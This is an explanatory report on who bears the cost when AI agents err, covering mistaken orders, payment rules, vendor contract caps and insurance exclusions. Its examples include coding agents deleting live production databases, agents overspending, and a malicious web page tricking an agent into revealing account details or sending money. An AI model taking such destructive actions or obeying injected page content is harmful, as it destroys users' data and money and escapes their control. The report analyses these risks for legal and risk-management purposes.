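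The result also depends on whether a person or an agent made the mistake. Suppose the salon's owner places the order herself, through the wholesaler's ordering bot, and types 1,000 instead of 10. Section 10 of the American Act lets an individual cancel if the bot gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must promptly report the mistake and either return the goods or follow the wholesaler's reasonable instructions. She loses the right if she has used or benefited from the goods. The wholesaler can't remove this right by contract, but it can prevent such cancellations by adding a screen where she confirms the quantity.

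The same right covers only human error, so it doesn't protect the owner if her agent made the mistake, even if the wholesaler's system never asked for confirmation. She loses this protection by having an agent place the order instead of placing it herself.

She could recover some protection by agreeing with the wholesaler on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows it, section 10 lets that side cancel an erroneous order that the other would have detected by following it too. For example, they might agree that the wholesaler's system must query any order above 50 bottles. If the system skipped the query, the salon could cancel a mistaken order above that size, whether a person or an agent had made the mistake.

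Consumers in the EU often don't need to prove a mistake, because they can withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days. A salon buying stock for its business doesn't have that right.

### Payments from bank accounts

If the agent has already paid, its user may want the bank to reverse the payment. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits these to transfers that someone else initiates without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. But if a consumer gives a relative a debit card and permission to use it, the consumer is fully liable even for transfers beyond what they allowed, until they tell the bank that the relative no longer has permission.

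An AI agent with account access would probably fall under the same rule. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives the example of a consumer who tells an agent to buy a replacement filter. If the agent buys the wrong one at twice the price, the payment is probably still authorised, and the consumer has no claim against the bank under Regulation E.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes the legal position between customers and banks as largely settled, but FBT Gibbons describes a gap that no regulator has addressed. Some caution is reasonable because the rule about exceeding authority refers to a "person", which the CFPB defines as a human being or an organisation. A court might regard the company running the agent as that person, or treat the agent as the consumer's own tool. The consumer would probably lose on either view, but no court seems to have decided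 the question.

If a malicious web page tricks an agent into revealing a consumer's account details and a thief uses them, the transfer should count as unauthorised, because the thief obtained access by fraud. If the page instead tricks the agent into sending the money, the bank could argue that the agent had the consumer's permission to make payments. Whether that argument would succeed also appears unsettled.

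Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts. Goodwin explains that a business and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for payment orders. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorised it. A firm that gives its agent working payment credentials will therefore struggle to recover a mistaken payment from the bank.

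### EU payment rules

Under the EU's Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the use of correct credentials doesn't necessarily prove consent. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A consumer who tells an agent only to compare prices could argue that they never consented to a purchase. The bank might reply that the consumer was grossly negligent in giving the agent their login, and gross negligence can leave the consumer with the whole loss.

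PSD2 also protects consumers who authorise a payment without agreeing on the exact amount. If the merchant takes more than the consumer could reasonably have expected, the consumer can ask for a refund within eight weeks. This might cover some of an agent's card purchases, but it wouldn't help someone whose agent bought the wrong item at a normal price. No EU court appears to have applied these rules to an AI agent.

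The EU also comes close to requiring human approval of individual online payments. The payer usually has to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, and the proof must be tied to the amount and the recipient. Small payments are among the exceptions. Suresh, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, says these rules can stop an agent from completing a purchase. Suresh works for the payment processor Worldpay, which wants agent purchases to go through.

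Visa's European programme handles the problem with passkeys, which let people confirm their identity on their own device. Visa says each transaction is linked to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction. The programme had gone live by July 2026 with more than 30 card issuers and four merchants, according to TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*.

### Who pays for a disputed card purchase

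American credit card law gives consumers another way to recover their money. Under Regulation Z, a purchase is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to Goodwin, this arguably includes purchases by an agent that exceeded its instructions. However, the consumer can still dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the card issuer credits the consumer and in practice recovers the money from the merchant.

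Goodwin warns that a consumer who dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to report a failed delivery, even if the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered. A merchant with too many disputes can also face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. Large merchants may be able to make the company that runs the agent cover these losses, but small ones usually can't. A company that lets its agent buy without asking the user can therefore leave part of the cost with merchants that had no say in that decision.

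If a thief uses a properly registered agent, the card issuer generally bears the fraud loss under existing rules, according to Suresh. Nobody has settled who pays when the agent misunderstands its user. American Express has promised to back its cardholders' purchases through registered agents, but this doesn't determine what the merchant loses.

Some agents may not use cards. Coinbase's x402 system lets them pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, and the payments settle immediately. FBT Gibbons points out that the payer has no right to a chargeback or to Regulation E's protection. A buyer could still sue the seller over a mistaken contract, but only after the money had gone.

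### Proof of what the user wanted

Visa released rules for agent payments on 18 April 2026, as Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026) report in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. Goodwin says a company offering agent payments must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction, and keep records of each transaction. The rules don't require the user to approve every purchase. TinyFish, a vendor's newsletter, reports that the rules also make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", and require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days.

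Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents as of April 2026, according to FBT Gibbons, although the company was already offering agent payment products. One of these, developed with Google, is Verifiable Intent. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record of who authorised the agent, what they asked for and how the purchase took place. If the user was present, it also records that they approved the shopping cart. Merchants can use the record to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

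Google's payment system uses two signed records, one for the user's instructions and one for the cart. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe limit each payment token to one merchant and one total. A token for $80 would have stopped the $8,000 shampoo order, but the agent could still have spent $80 on the wrong shampoo.

A better record doesn't always help the user. If the salon's owner had signed an instruction to buy 10 bottles, the record would show that the agent had exceeded it. If she had signed "restock shampoo, up to $10,000", the record would support the wholesaler and the company running the agent. TinyFish notes that the records Visa requires show what the agent bought but not how it interpreted the instruction. Neither Visa nor Mastercard had a public dispute category for agents' mistakes when TinyFish reviewed their guides.

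Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the traveller set. The connection leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, while the company that runs the agent could answer that nobody specified a longer connection. No statute settles this dispute, so a court would have to examine what the traveller said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

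Asking the traveller to approve the itinerary and the merchant's terms before payment would prevent many such disputes. Goodwin acknowledges that requiring approval for every purchase would make the product less attractive, and recommends it only for riskier purchases, such as those with unusual merchants or amounts. A booking with a one-hour connection on an ordinary airline might not require approval under that rule, and the traveller's chance of compensation would then depend heavily on the agent company's terms.

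## How contracts divide the risk between developer, vendor and customer

If an AI agent destroys a company's own records, the company will usually have to claim under its contract with the agent's supplier, because tort law seldom compensates businesses for purely financial losses. Under the standard business terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, the customer bears most of such a loss. All three promise to protect customers against some copyright lawsuits, but none makes a similar promise about damage an agent causes.

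### Three sets of standard terms

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the business agreements of OpenAI and Microsoft. Its last row also draws on OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Microsoft's product terms for its online services. The OpenAI agreement is the May 2025 text. The version dated 1 January 2026 kept the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses, according to *OpenAI Business Terms* in ConductAtlas' automated archive of companies' terms. The Microsoft agreement comes from a reseller's website, and some customers will have signed other versions.

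| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will materially match its documentation | Online services will meet their published service levels |
| Indirect losses | Excluded, with lost profits and data as examples | Excluded, with lost profits as an example | Excluded, along with all lost profits and business information |
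| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Subscription fees for that product in the 12 months before the incident |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| What the developer's indemnity covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
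| Responsibility for agents | Customer answers for activity on its account and decides where human review is appropriate | Customer answers for agents' actions and must oversee them | Customer answers for any agent it creates |

Anthropic's terms make no exception to their liability cap for gross negligence (an extreme lack of care), though the cap applies only as far as the law allows.

A direct loss follows naturally from the failure, such as the cost of rebuilding a deleted database. An indirect loss is a further consequence, such as a contract the customer loses because its service was down. Microsoft excludes lost business information altogether. Anthropic lists lost data as an example of an indirect loss, so a customer could argue that the cost of restoring its database is direct and therefore recoverable. OpenAI's exclusion doesn't mention data, which makes that argument easier. Even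 if the customer won the argument, the cap would still limit how much it could recover.

### What a year's fees are worth

If the salon software firm pays $500 a month for its coding agent, it could recover at most $6,000 after a year. If the agent deleted the database in the second month, the limit might be $500, because the cap counts only what the firm has already paid. Microsoft's cap applies to each product separately, so a firm that pays $50,000 a year for office software and $2,000 for an agent could recover only $2,000 for the agent's mistakes.

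A cap based on fees also does not depend on the value of what the agent can access. If competition halved the price of coding agents, the firm's maximum claim would halve too, even though its database would be worth just as much.

The firm is especially exposed because it has customers of its own. Suppose 200 salons each pay it $1,200 a year under contracts that also cap liability at a year's fees. The firm could owe the salons up to $240,000 and recover no more than $6,000 from the developer. A company with several suppliers may also have to claim under separate contracts, each with its own cap, while the suppliers blame one another. PocketOS, for example, was using Cursor's coding agent, Anthropic's model and Railway's hosting when it lost its database.

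Contracts can give customers less protection for new features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit the company's liability for beta and preview services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower. Auto mode began as a research preview, so a claim about an early failure might have been worth at most $1,000. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services, and ConductAtlas records the same clause in the 2026 version of OpenAI's agreement.

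Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude's individual Pro and Max plans, even when people use them for work or to run Claude Code. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) caps Anthropic's liability at $100 or the past six months' fees, whichever is greater. Users must also cover Anthropic's losses from claims related to their use of the service or the agent's actions, a much broader promise than business customers make. A founder who runs a company on a $100-a-month plan could recover at most $600 from Anthropic and might owe it far more.

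### Protection against copyright claims

If someone sues a business customer because Claude's output infringed a copyright, Anthropic will defend the case and pay any damages the court awards, and the cap doesn't apply. OpenAI and Microsoft offer similar protection. This protection wouldn't help the salon software firm, because neither the salons' lost records nor the client's allergic reaction involves intellectual property.

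A reasonable explanation for the difference is that developers can estimate the risk of copyright claims more easily than the risk of a deletion. Copyright claims often concern the data the developer chose for training, and the risk is fairly similar from one customer to the next, so the developer can include it in the price. The damage from a deletion depends much more on the customer's own systems.

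A customer can lose this protection by turning off safety features. OpenAI won't cover a claim about output if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use a "relevant" safety feature. A customer that has only turned off approval prompts should still be covered, since those have little to do with copyright. Microsoft requires that the customer hasn't disabled the product's content filters or "other safety systems", and doesn't limit this to relevant ones. It might therefore argue that a company lost its copyright protection by turning off an agent's approval prompts. A customer could ask Microsoft to rule out this strange result in writing.

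Customers also have to track documents outside the main contract. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), from the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that in June Microsoft removed its statement that the copyright commitment covered Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. The protection continued, but only through a separate documentation page. Under that page's conditions, customers that connect an outside model generally lose protection for that model's output.

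### Who has to supervise the agent

OpenAI's terms deal with agents most directly. Customers decide what access, authority and instructions to give OpenAI's agentic features, and are responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, including purchases. They must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. The clause doesn't require a review before each action, so a firm that ran an agent in a tightly restricted sandbox and checked the work afterwards could argue that it had complied. A firm that let an agent delete live records unsupervised would find that difficult to argue.

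This clause may not cover Codex, which has a separate section dealing only with software licences. This may not matter much, because OpenAI's main agreement already makes customers responsible for all activity on their accounts.

An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made customers responsible for evaluating output, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". The 2025 agreement kept that duty but dropped the reference to human review. The November 2026 service terms now contain a more detailed duty to oversee agents.

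Anthropic requires business customers to decide whether outputs suit their purpose, including where human review is appropriate, before using or sharing them. This requirement is easier to apply to a draft email than to a deletion, which the agent has already carried out before anyone can review it. Anthropic's consumer terms mention an agent's "Actions" separately from its outputs, while the business terms mention only outputs. A business customer could therefore argue that the review clause doesn't cover actions. But business customers are still responsible for all activity on their accounts.

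Microsoft makes customers responsible for the design, development and use of any agent they create with its AI services. This clearly covers a booking assistant that the salon software firm builds, but less clearly covers a ready-made agent that Microsoft supplies. The wording is from August 2026, and Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists another clarification to that part of the terms in November. Microsoft's older *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* required customers to "implement meaningful human oversight" where appropriate, but did not specify what would count.

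### When the default and the advice differ

Suppose the salon software firm had kept Claude Code's new default, auto mode, and the agent had then deleted the live database. In a dispute, the firm could cite Anthropic's announcement that auto mode was the default, and Anthropic could cite the same announcement's recommendation that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

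Anthropic would say that its advice covers deletions from a live database. The firm had agreed to decide where human review was appropriate, and it could have switched to manual approval before working on production systems while keeping automated review for everything else. Claude Code checks most of a customer's own permission rules before the automated reviewer sees an action, so the firm might have blocked such deletions with a rule.

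The firm would point out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. A busy engineer could reasonably conclude that returning to manual approval would make the firm less safe. The advice about production infrastructure also comes near the end of an article that takes about 16 minutes to read. The firm could ask why the product didn't repeat that advice when the agent was about to change a live database.

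Users of individual plans could make a similar complaint. Anthropic's consumer terms warn them not to rely on an agent's actions without independently confirming that they are accurate. Yet auto mode, the default on those plans, lets many actions run before the user has seen them. Anthropic could reply that users can choose manual approval and that the terms plainly warn that actions may not work as intended.

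The firm might win this argument and still recover very little. Anthropic gives no warranty about the service's performance, so the firm would probably have to claim negligence or misrepresentation. The cap covers tort claims as well. Under OpenAI's warranty, a customer could claim for breach of contract if the manual stated that Codex would ask before leaving the sandbox and Codex left without asking. Ignoring the manual's warnings would weaken the customer's case.

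Proving gross negligence would remove the cap under OpenAI's and Microsoft's agreements. Gross negligence would be difficult to prove against a developer that had tested its automated reviewer, published the miss rate and advised people to check high-stakes changes. It would be easier to prove if the developer knew an update had broken the reviewer but left the update in place.

Anthropic and OpenAI require most disputes with business customers to go to arbitration, which is usually private, so other customers may never learn how an arbitrator weighed a default setting against the advice that came with it. A customer that can recover at most $6,000 may also decide that a claim isn't worth the cost.

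### The vendors' case for caps

Developers argue that they can't see or price what each customer stands to lose. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) supports the factual part of this argument, pointing out that the same model may be harmless in a test environment, expensive when it moves a company's live data and catastrophic in a regulated financial process. A developer that accepted unlimited liability at a single price would be charging cautious customers for the risks of customers such as banks.

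In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, charging every customer the same price made those with little at stake overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and gave financial companies a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. Adjusting the price for the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. The simulation probably makes accurate pricing look easier than it is, because Xu and colleagues used their own rules to calculate the losses. It is still plausible that a single price would make low-risk customers subsidize financial companies, since a bank has far more to lose than a company testing a website.

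Caps also protect a developer when many customers claim at once. If a faulty update made an automated reviewer approve dangerous deletions, thousands of customers might lose data on the same day. Unlimited liability could bankrupt the developer before it had paid most of them.

A cap can also encourage the customer to take care, for instance by not giving the agent the password to its live database. But the salon software firm's own cap leaves much of the loss with the salons, which weakens the firm's incentive to be careful.

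The argument is less convincing for risks that the developer understands better than its customers do. The developer knows how often its automated reviewer fails, tests each update and chooses the default setting. A standard cap limits the developer's liability whether the cause is a broken reviewer or a customer's careless choice of permissions. A developer could instead accept more liability for failures of its own controls and leave customers responsible for the access they grant. It could also ask customers how much they could lose, as insurers do, and charge more for a higher cap.

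### What customers negotiate

Signed contracts for agents are usually confidential, so there is little public evidence of what companies obtain by negotiating. stateofai.pages.dev, a wiki on AI contracts, cites a March 2025 benchmark by the contract analysis company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, in which 88% of AI vendors capped their liability and 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity. The benchmark predates most of today's agent products, and its figures describe what vendors offered rather than what customers negotiated. The wiki also wrongly attributes Anthropic's consumer cap to its commercial terms, so it is better to check the wiki's figures against the original.

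Law Insider, a contract database, lists 64 documents based on Microsoft's customer agreement that contain the 12-month cap. It also lists seven Microsoft enterprise agreements with a similar cap and two with a cap of 24 times the monthly fee, so some large customers seem to have obtained about twice the usual amount. These contracts happened to become public, so they aren't a representative sample, and they aren't specifically about agents.

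Large customers of cloud services often negotiate a separate, higher liability cap for data breaches, called a super-cap. A company that uses agents would need to check the wording, because a clause about unauthorised access might not cover an agent that deletes records with a valid password. The clause would be safer if it mentioned deletion and corruption of data by an agent, and treated the cost of restoring the data as a direct loss. Otherwise, the exclusion of indirect losses could make the higher cap useless.

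A customer could also negotiate how the agent works. The contract might limit the systems the agent can reach and require human approval for listed actions, such as deleting live data, sending messages to clients or paying more than $1,000. It could also prevent the vendor from widening permissions or removing an approval step without the customer's consent, which would be useful after a year in which vendors changed their defaults. These terms would give the customer specific promises to enforce, which it doesn't have when it buys a service "as is".

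An approval clause can help the vendor or the customer, depending on its wording. If the vendor promises that its software will stop and ask before deleting live data, the customer has a claim when the software doesn't ask. If the customer promises that a person will approve every deletion, it could lose its claim by missing one approval. Under either version, an engineer could also spend all day answering prompts if the clause covers too many actions.

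Enforcing any of these promises requires logs of what the agent did and whether it asked for approval first. A customer might require the vendor to keep the logs for a year and hand them over after an accident. It could also ask for an audit of the approval controls. OpenAI already gives customers its security audit reports once a year on request, but a security audit doesn't necessarily test whether an agent obeys its approval settings. A duty to report incidents promptly would help other customers as well as the victim. If one customer's agent deleted a database because of a fault in the automated reviewer, the others could switch to manual approval until the vendor fixed it.

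Limited permissions and good logs also make the vendor's risk easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues conclude that losses from an agent are predictable enough to price only if the agent has a defined role, limited permissions and a history of comparable work. A customer that accepts those conditions can therefore use them to negotiate a higher cap. A small firm that buys its agent online will usually have to accept the standard terms, and can protect itself better through its own settings and backups.

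### What a contract can't do

None of these clauses binds the allergic salon client, who could sue the developer in tort, where the developer's cap wouldn't apply. But the contract may determine who pays in the end. Microsoft's agreement requires customers to defend the company against claims that their use of a product harmed a third party, and the cap doesn't limit that obligation. If the client sued Microsoft over an agent the company had supplied, Microsoft could ask the salon software firm to pay.

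Microsoft's product terms go further for "high-risk uses", in which a failure could cause death, serious injury or physical damage. The customer must cover the resulting claims without a cap, even if Microsoft was negligent. The firm would argue that a booking system is not a high-risk use, while Microsoft could point to the allergy records. OpenAI's customers must cover claims related to applications they build on its services. That would include a booking assistant that runs on an OpenAI model, but probably not a booking system that an engineer merely edited with Codex.

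English courts have accepted an arrangement of this kind. In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver to a customer, and the driver's negligence killed a man. The hire company was liable to the man's widow, but its contract let it recover the money from the customer. The court allowed this because the widow's right to compensation was unaffected. A developer that rents out an agent could rely on similar reasoning.

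A contract can't exclude some kinds of liability. English law doesn't let a business limit its liability for death or injury resulting from its negligence, and Microsoft's agreement includes an exception for this. California law doesn't let a company exempt itself from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court held that this also prevents a company from capping the damages for wilful injury. Neither rule helps a customer much when an accidental deletion causes only financial loss. Under the EU's product liability directive, a contract can't reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

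Consumers have more protection than businesses. In the EU, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Anthropic acknowledges in its consumer terms that some of its exclusions may not apply everywhere, and OpenAI has a separate contract for individuals in Europe, the *Europe Terms of Use*.

Legal protection for business customers varies by country. German courts also review standard terms between companies. Australia's rules on unfair terms cover businesses with fewer than 100 employees or an annual turnover below A$10 million. In England, a cap in a company's standard terms generally has to be reasonable, and the court considers the company's resources and whether it could have bought insurance. But Anthropic's contracts with British businesses specify Irish law, so a British customer might first have to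 show that the English test applies. A small American firm usually has the least protection, because American courts generally enforce caps between businesses.

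## What insurance excludes and what it covers

The salon software firm could owe its customers up to $240,000 after the deletion and recover no more than $6,000 from the agent's developer. Insurance might pay much of the difference, but businesses buy separate policies for different kinds of events, and insurers designed most of these policies before companies gave AI agents passwords to live databases. Since January 2026, some insurers have also been moving to exclude AI.

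### One deletion, five policies

Commercial general liability insurance pays if a business injures someone or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. It is the policy most likely to pay for the allergic client's hospital stay. It would do little for the salons, because the standard American form doesn't treat electronic data as tangible property and excludes liability for losing it. The current form exempts bodily injury from that exclusion, which helps with the client's claim, but the insurer may have added a technology services exclusion that removes this cover.

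The salons' claims fit better under technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), which covers customers' financial losses from mistakes in a technology product or service. Because it is liability insurance, it wouldn't cover the firm's own cost of rebuilding the database. It also tends to exclude liability from promises that go further than the law requires. If the firm had agreed in a developer's standard terms to cover that developer's losses, it might have to pay for them itself.

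Cyber insurance pays for the policyholder's own recovery costs and lost income, but usually only after a security event. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that an agent can cause a loss without one, particularly when it uses access the company deliberately gave it. The salon software firm's agent did this. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures or an employee's mistaken deletion, which would help the firm if the wording included software. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that a review after the summer's incidents, with input from about 700 security chiefs, advised them to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover an agent's actions.

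Crime insurance covers stolen money, and nobody stole anything from the salon software firm. It wouldn't help if the agent paid the wrong invoice either. If a malicious web page tricked the agent into sending money to a thief, the firm would have a better claim, but cover for tricked payments often applies only if someone deceived an employee.

Directors' and officers' insurance (D&O) covers claims against executives over how they ran the company. An investor might sue the firm's chief executive for falsely saying that engineers approved every change to live data. The policy could pay for that lawsuit but would normally exclude the client's injury.

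How a claimant's lawyer describes the accident can therefore decide which policy pays. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, calls this "classification risk". It also warns that insurers are narrowing each type of policy separately, so a company with several policies could have a loss that none of them covers. For example, a cyber insurer might call the deletion a service error, while the tech E&O insurer refuses to cover errors by AI.

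CSIS reproduces a chart from the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that shows whether eight types of insurance policy cover 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, the chart marks 13 as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. This makes the gap in coverage look larger than it is, because a company needs only one policy to cover each loss and wouldn't expect some policies to apply, such as crime insurance for an allergic reaction.

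### Cover that nobody priced

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still pay for losses an agent causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and researchers from insurers, brokers and AI developers, says insurers have largely failed to price this silent cover. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in conventional policies. AIUC sells insurance written specifically for agents, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary policies are unsuitable. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re similarly said in February that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks.

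Silent cover can be good for the policyholder, because American courts usually interpret an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it, and the policyholder has paid nothing extra for the AI risk. But the policyholder may not find out whether it is covered until after an accident and a dispute.

About twenty years ago, insurers discovered that ordinary policies were covering data breaches they had never priced. They added exclusions and built a separate market in cyber insurance (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Lyons thinks the same is happening with AI, only faster. Many companies could lose cover in the meantime without replacing it. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk, says most businesses haven't bought AI-specific policies (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

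### The exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes the forms on which most American general liability policies are based. In January 2026 it introduced three exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to use. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each.

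| Form | What it removes | Effect on the allergic client's claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover | Probably ends cover |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury from general liability cover | None |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and finished work | Matters only if the firm relies on that separate cover |

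All three exclusions define generative AI as a machine-learning system "with the ability to create content or responses", including code. Big "I", an association of independent insurance agents, reproduces the wording in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The definition depends on what the system can do, so a coding agent qualifies even when it deletes files rather than writing them.

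CG 40 47 applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI. Many American courts read that phrase as requiring only a fairly loose connection, though they also tend to read exclusions narrowly. The salon software firm could say that the injury arose from the missing backup, or from the stylist's failure to ask about allergies. Its insurer would answer that the stylist would have had the note if the agent hadn't deleted it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that no leading case yet showed how courts would interpret these exclusions.

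CG 40 47 would hardly affect the salons' claims, because general liability insurance didn't cover their lost data anyway. The exclusion mainly affects people like the client, whose injuries the policy would otherwise cover and who never agreed to the firm's liability cap. The firm would also have to pay for its own legal defense, which a general liability insurer normally provides for claims it covers.

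W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for D&O, errors and omissions (E&O), and fiduciary policies. It excludes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. CSIS points out that the insurer can invoke it even if a claimant only alleges that AI was involved. The salons' claims under the firm's tech E&O policy would almost certainly fall within that wording. Berkley's exclusion also extends to a company's policies and procedures on AI, so it could remove cover for a claim that the firm had no proper rule on human approval. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* cautions that such broad wording doesn't necessarily settle whether a loss is covered.

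ISO confirmed on 10 July that it was also drafting exclusions for agentic AI. OpenAI had not yet disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have prompted the work, though it may well have increased insurers' interest.

### How many insurers use them

More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, according to CSIS. Regulators approved more than 80% of the requests that The Information examined, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most (PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*).

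Insuraviews, which tracks insurers' filings, says regulators approved only about 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports these figures from a webinar on filings made up to 21 April. The two approval rates probably come from different sets of filings, and many of those in the Insuraviews data may still have been awaiting a decision. Regulators have seldom refused filings, and their reasons for doing so included overly broad wording and poor definitions of generative AI.

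An insurer can file an exclusion and never put it in a policy. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use the one it filed. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A founder of Testudo, which sells replacement cover, made the boldest forecast in the Big "I" article on the forms, that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. McMullin also expects wide adoption but thinks some insurers will hold back, because an aggressive exclusion makes a policy harder to sell.

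About 40% of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim exceeds the limit of an ordinary policy. A company could therefore keep its basic cover and still lose most of its protection. If it had a $1 million general liability policy and a $5 million umbrella policy that excludes AI, it would have to pay $2 million of a $3 million AI-related injury claim itself.

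### Insurers that keep AI covered

Cyber insurers were generally clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it, according to an August Reuters article carried by Claims Journal. Reuters spoke to eight executives at major companies, as well as analysts. QBE says its cyber policies still cover losses when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley says it is developing cover for new AI risks, and MSIG is reviewing its wording. CFC, another specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June, according to CSIS.

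QBE's assurance would probably help a company in Hugging Face's position more than one in PocketOS's. The intrusion at Hugging Face was ordinary, although the intruder was unusual, and cyber policies commonly cover forensic specialists and system recovery. An insurer that paid those costs might then try to recover them from OpenAI. At PocketOS, the agent used a working access token. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that cases without a conventional attacker or unauthorised access are harder. Some executives told Reuters that the industry is also discussing exclusions for cases where an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision.

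Whether a company keeps its cover may depend on what it tells its insurer. CSIS says Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before they provide cover. Suppose the salon software firm answered in June that its engineers approved every command, and in August the developer made automated review the default for convenience. The answer was true in June, so the insurer's rights would depend on whether the policy required the firm to report changes. If the firm repeated the answer at renewal without checking, the insurer might be able to cancel the policy from the start because the answer was now false.

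### Executives' personal liability

Fenwick considers the D&O exclusions among the most significant recent changes in the market, because lawsuits against executives over AI are increasing. Investors have accused companies of exaggerating what their AI can do, and regulators have opened investigations. McMullin expects the first major court disputes over AI exclusions to involve D&O and E&O policies.

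Directors of an American company rarely have to pay damages just because a business decision turned out badly. Under Delaware law, which governs many large companies, they can be personally liable if they acted in bad faith, for instance by ignoring repeated warnings about a serious risk. Directors who knew the company's AI agents had twice deleted customer data, and still left those agents with unrestricted access, would be at greater risk of liability than directors who approved a well-tested automated reviewer.

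D&O insurance is particularly valuable when shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Delaware generally doesn't let the company reimburse a director for a judgment or settlement in these suits, so an AI exclusion could leave the director to pay personally. That risk gives executives a reason to keep human approval for dangerous actions, which offsets their fear of losing their jobs for adopting AI too slowly. This incentive is probably weak while an executive is fully covered, and stronger once the insurer adds an exclusion and the executive notices it.

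### Policies written for AI

Several insurers sell affirmative cover. CSIS describes the products in the table, and Big "I" gives more detail on Testudo's.

| Product | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed target | Needs a measurable target for a defined system |
| Armilla | AI underperformance, false or inaccurate output, and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
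| Testudo | Third parties' claims over financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, infringement or disclosed data | Not for companies that develop or sell generative AI |
| AXA XL's generative AI endorsement | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights, and breaches of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |

A performance target works well for tools like the mortgage-screening one that Munich Re insures after evaluating it, but is less suited to rare disasters. If the salon software firm's agent had to keep its error rate below 1% and made one mistake in 10,000 actions, it would easily meet the target, even if that mistake deleted the database.

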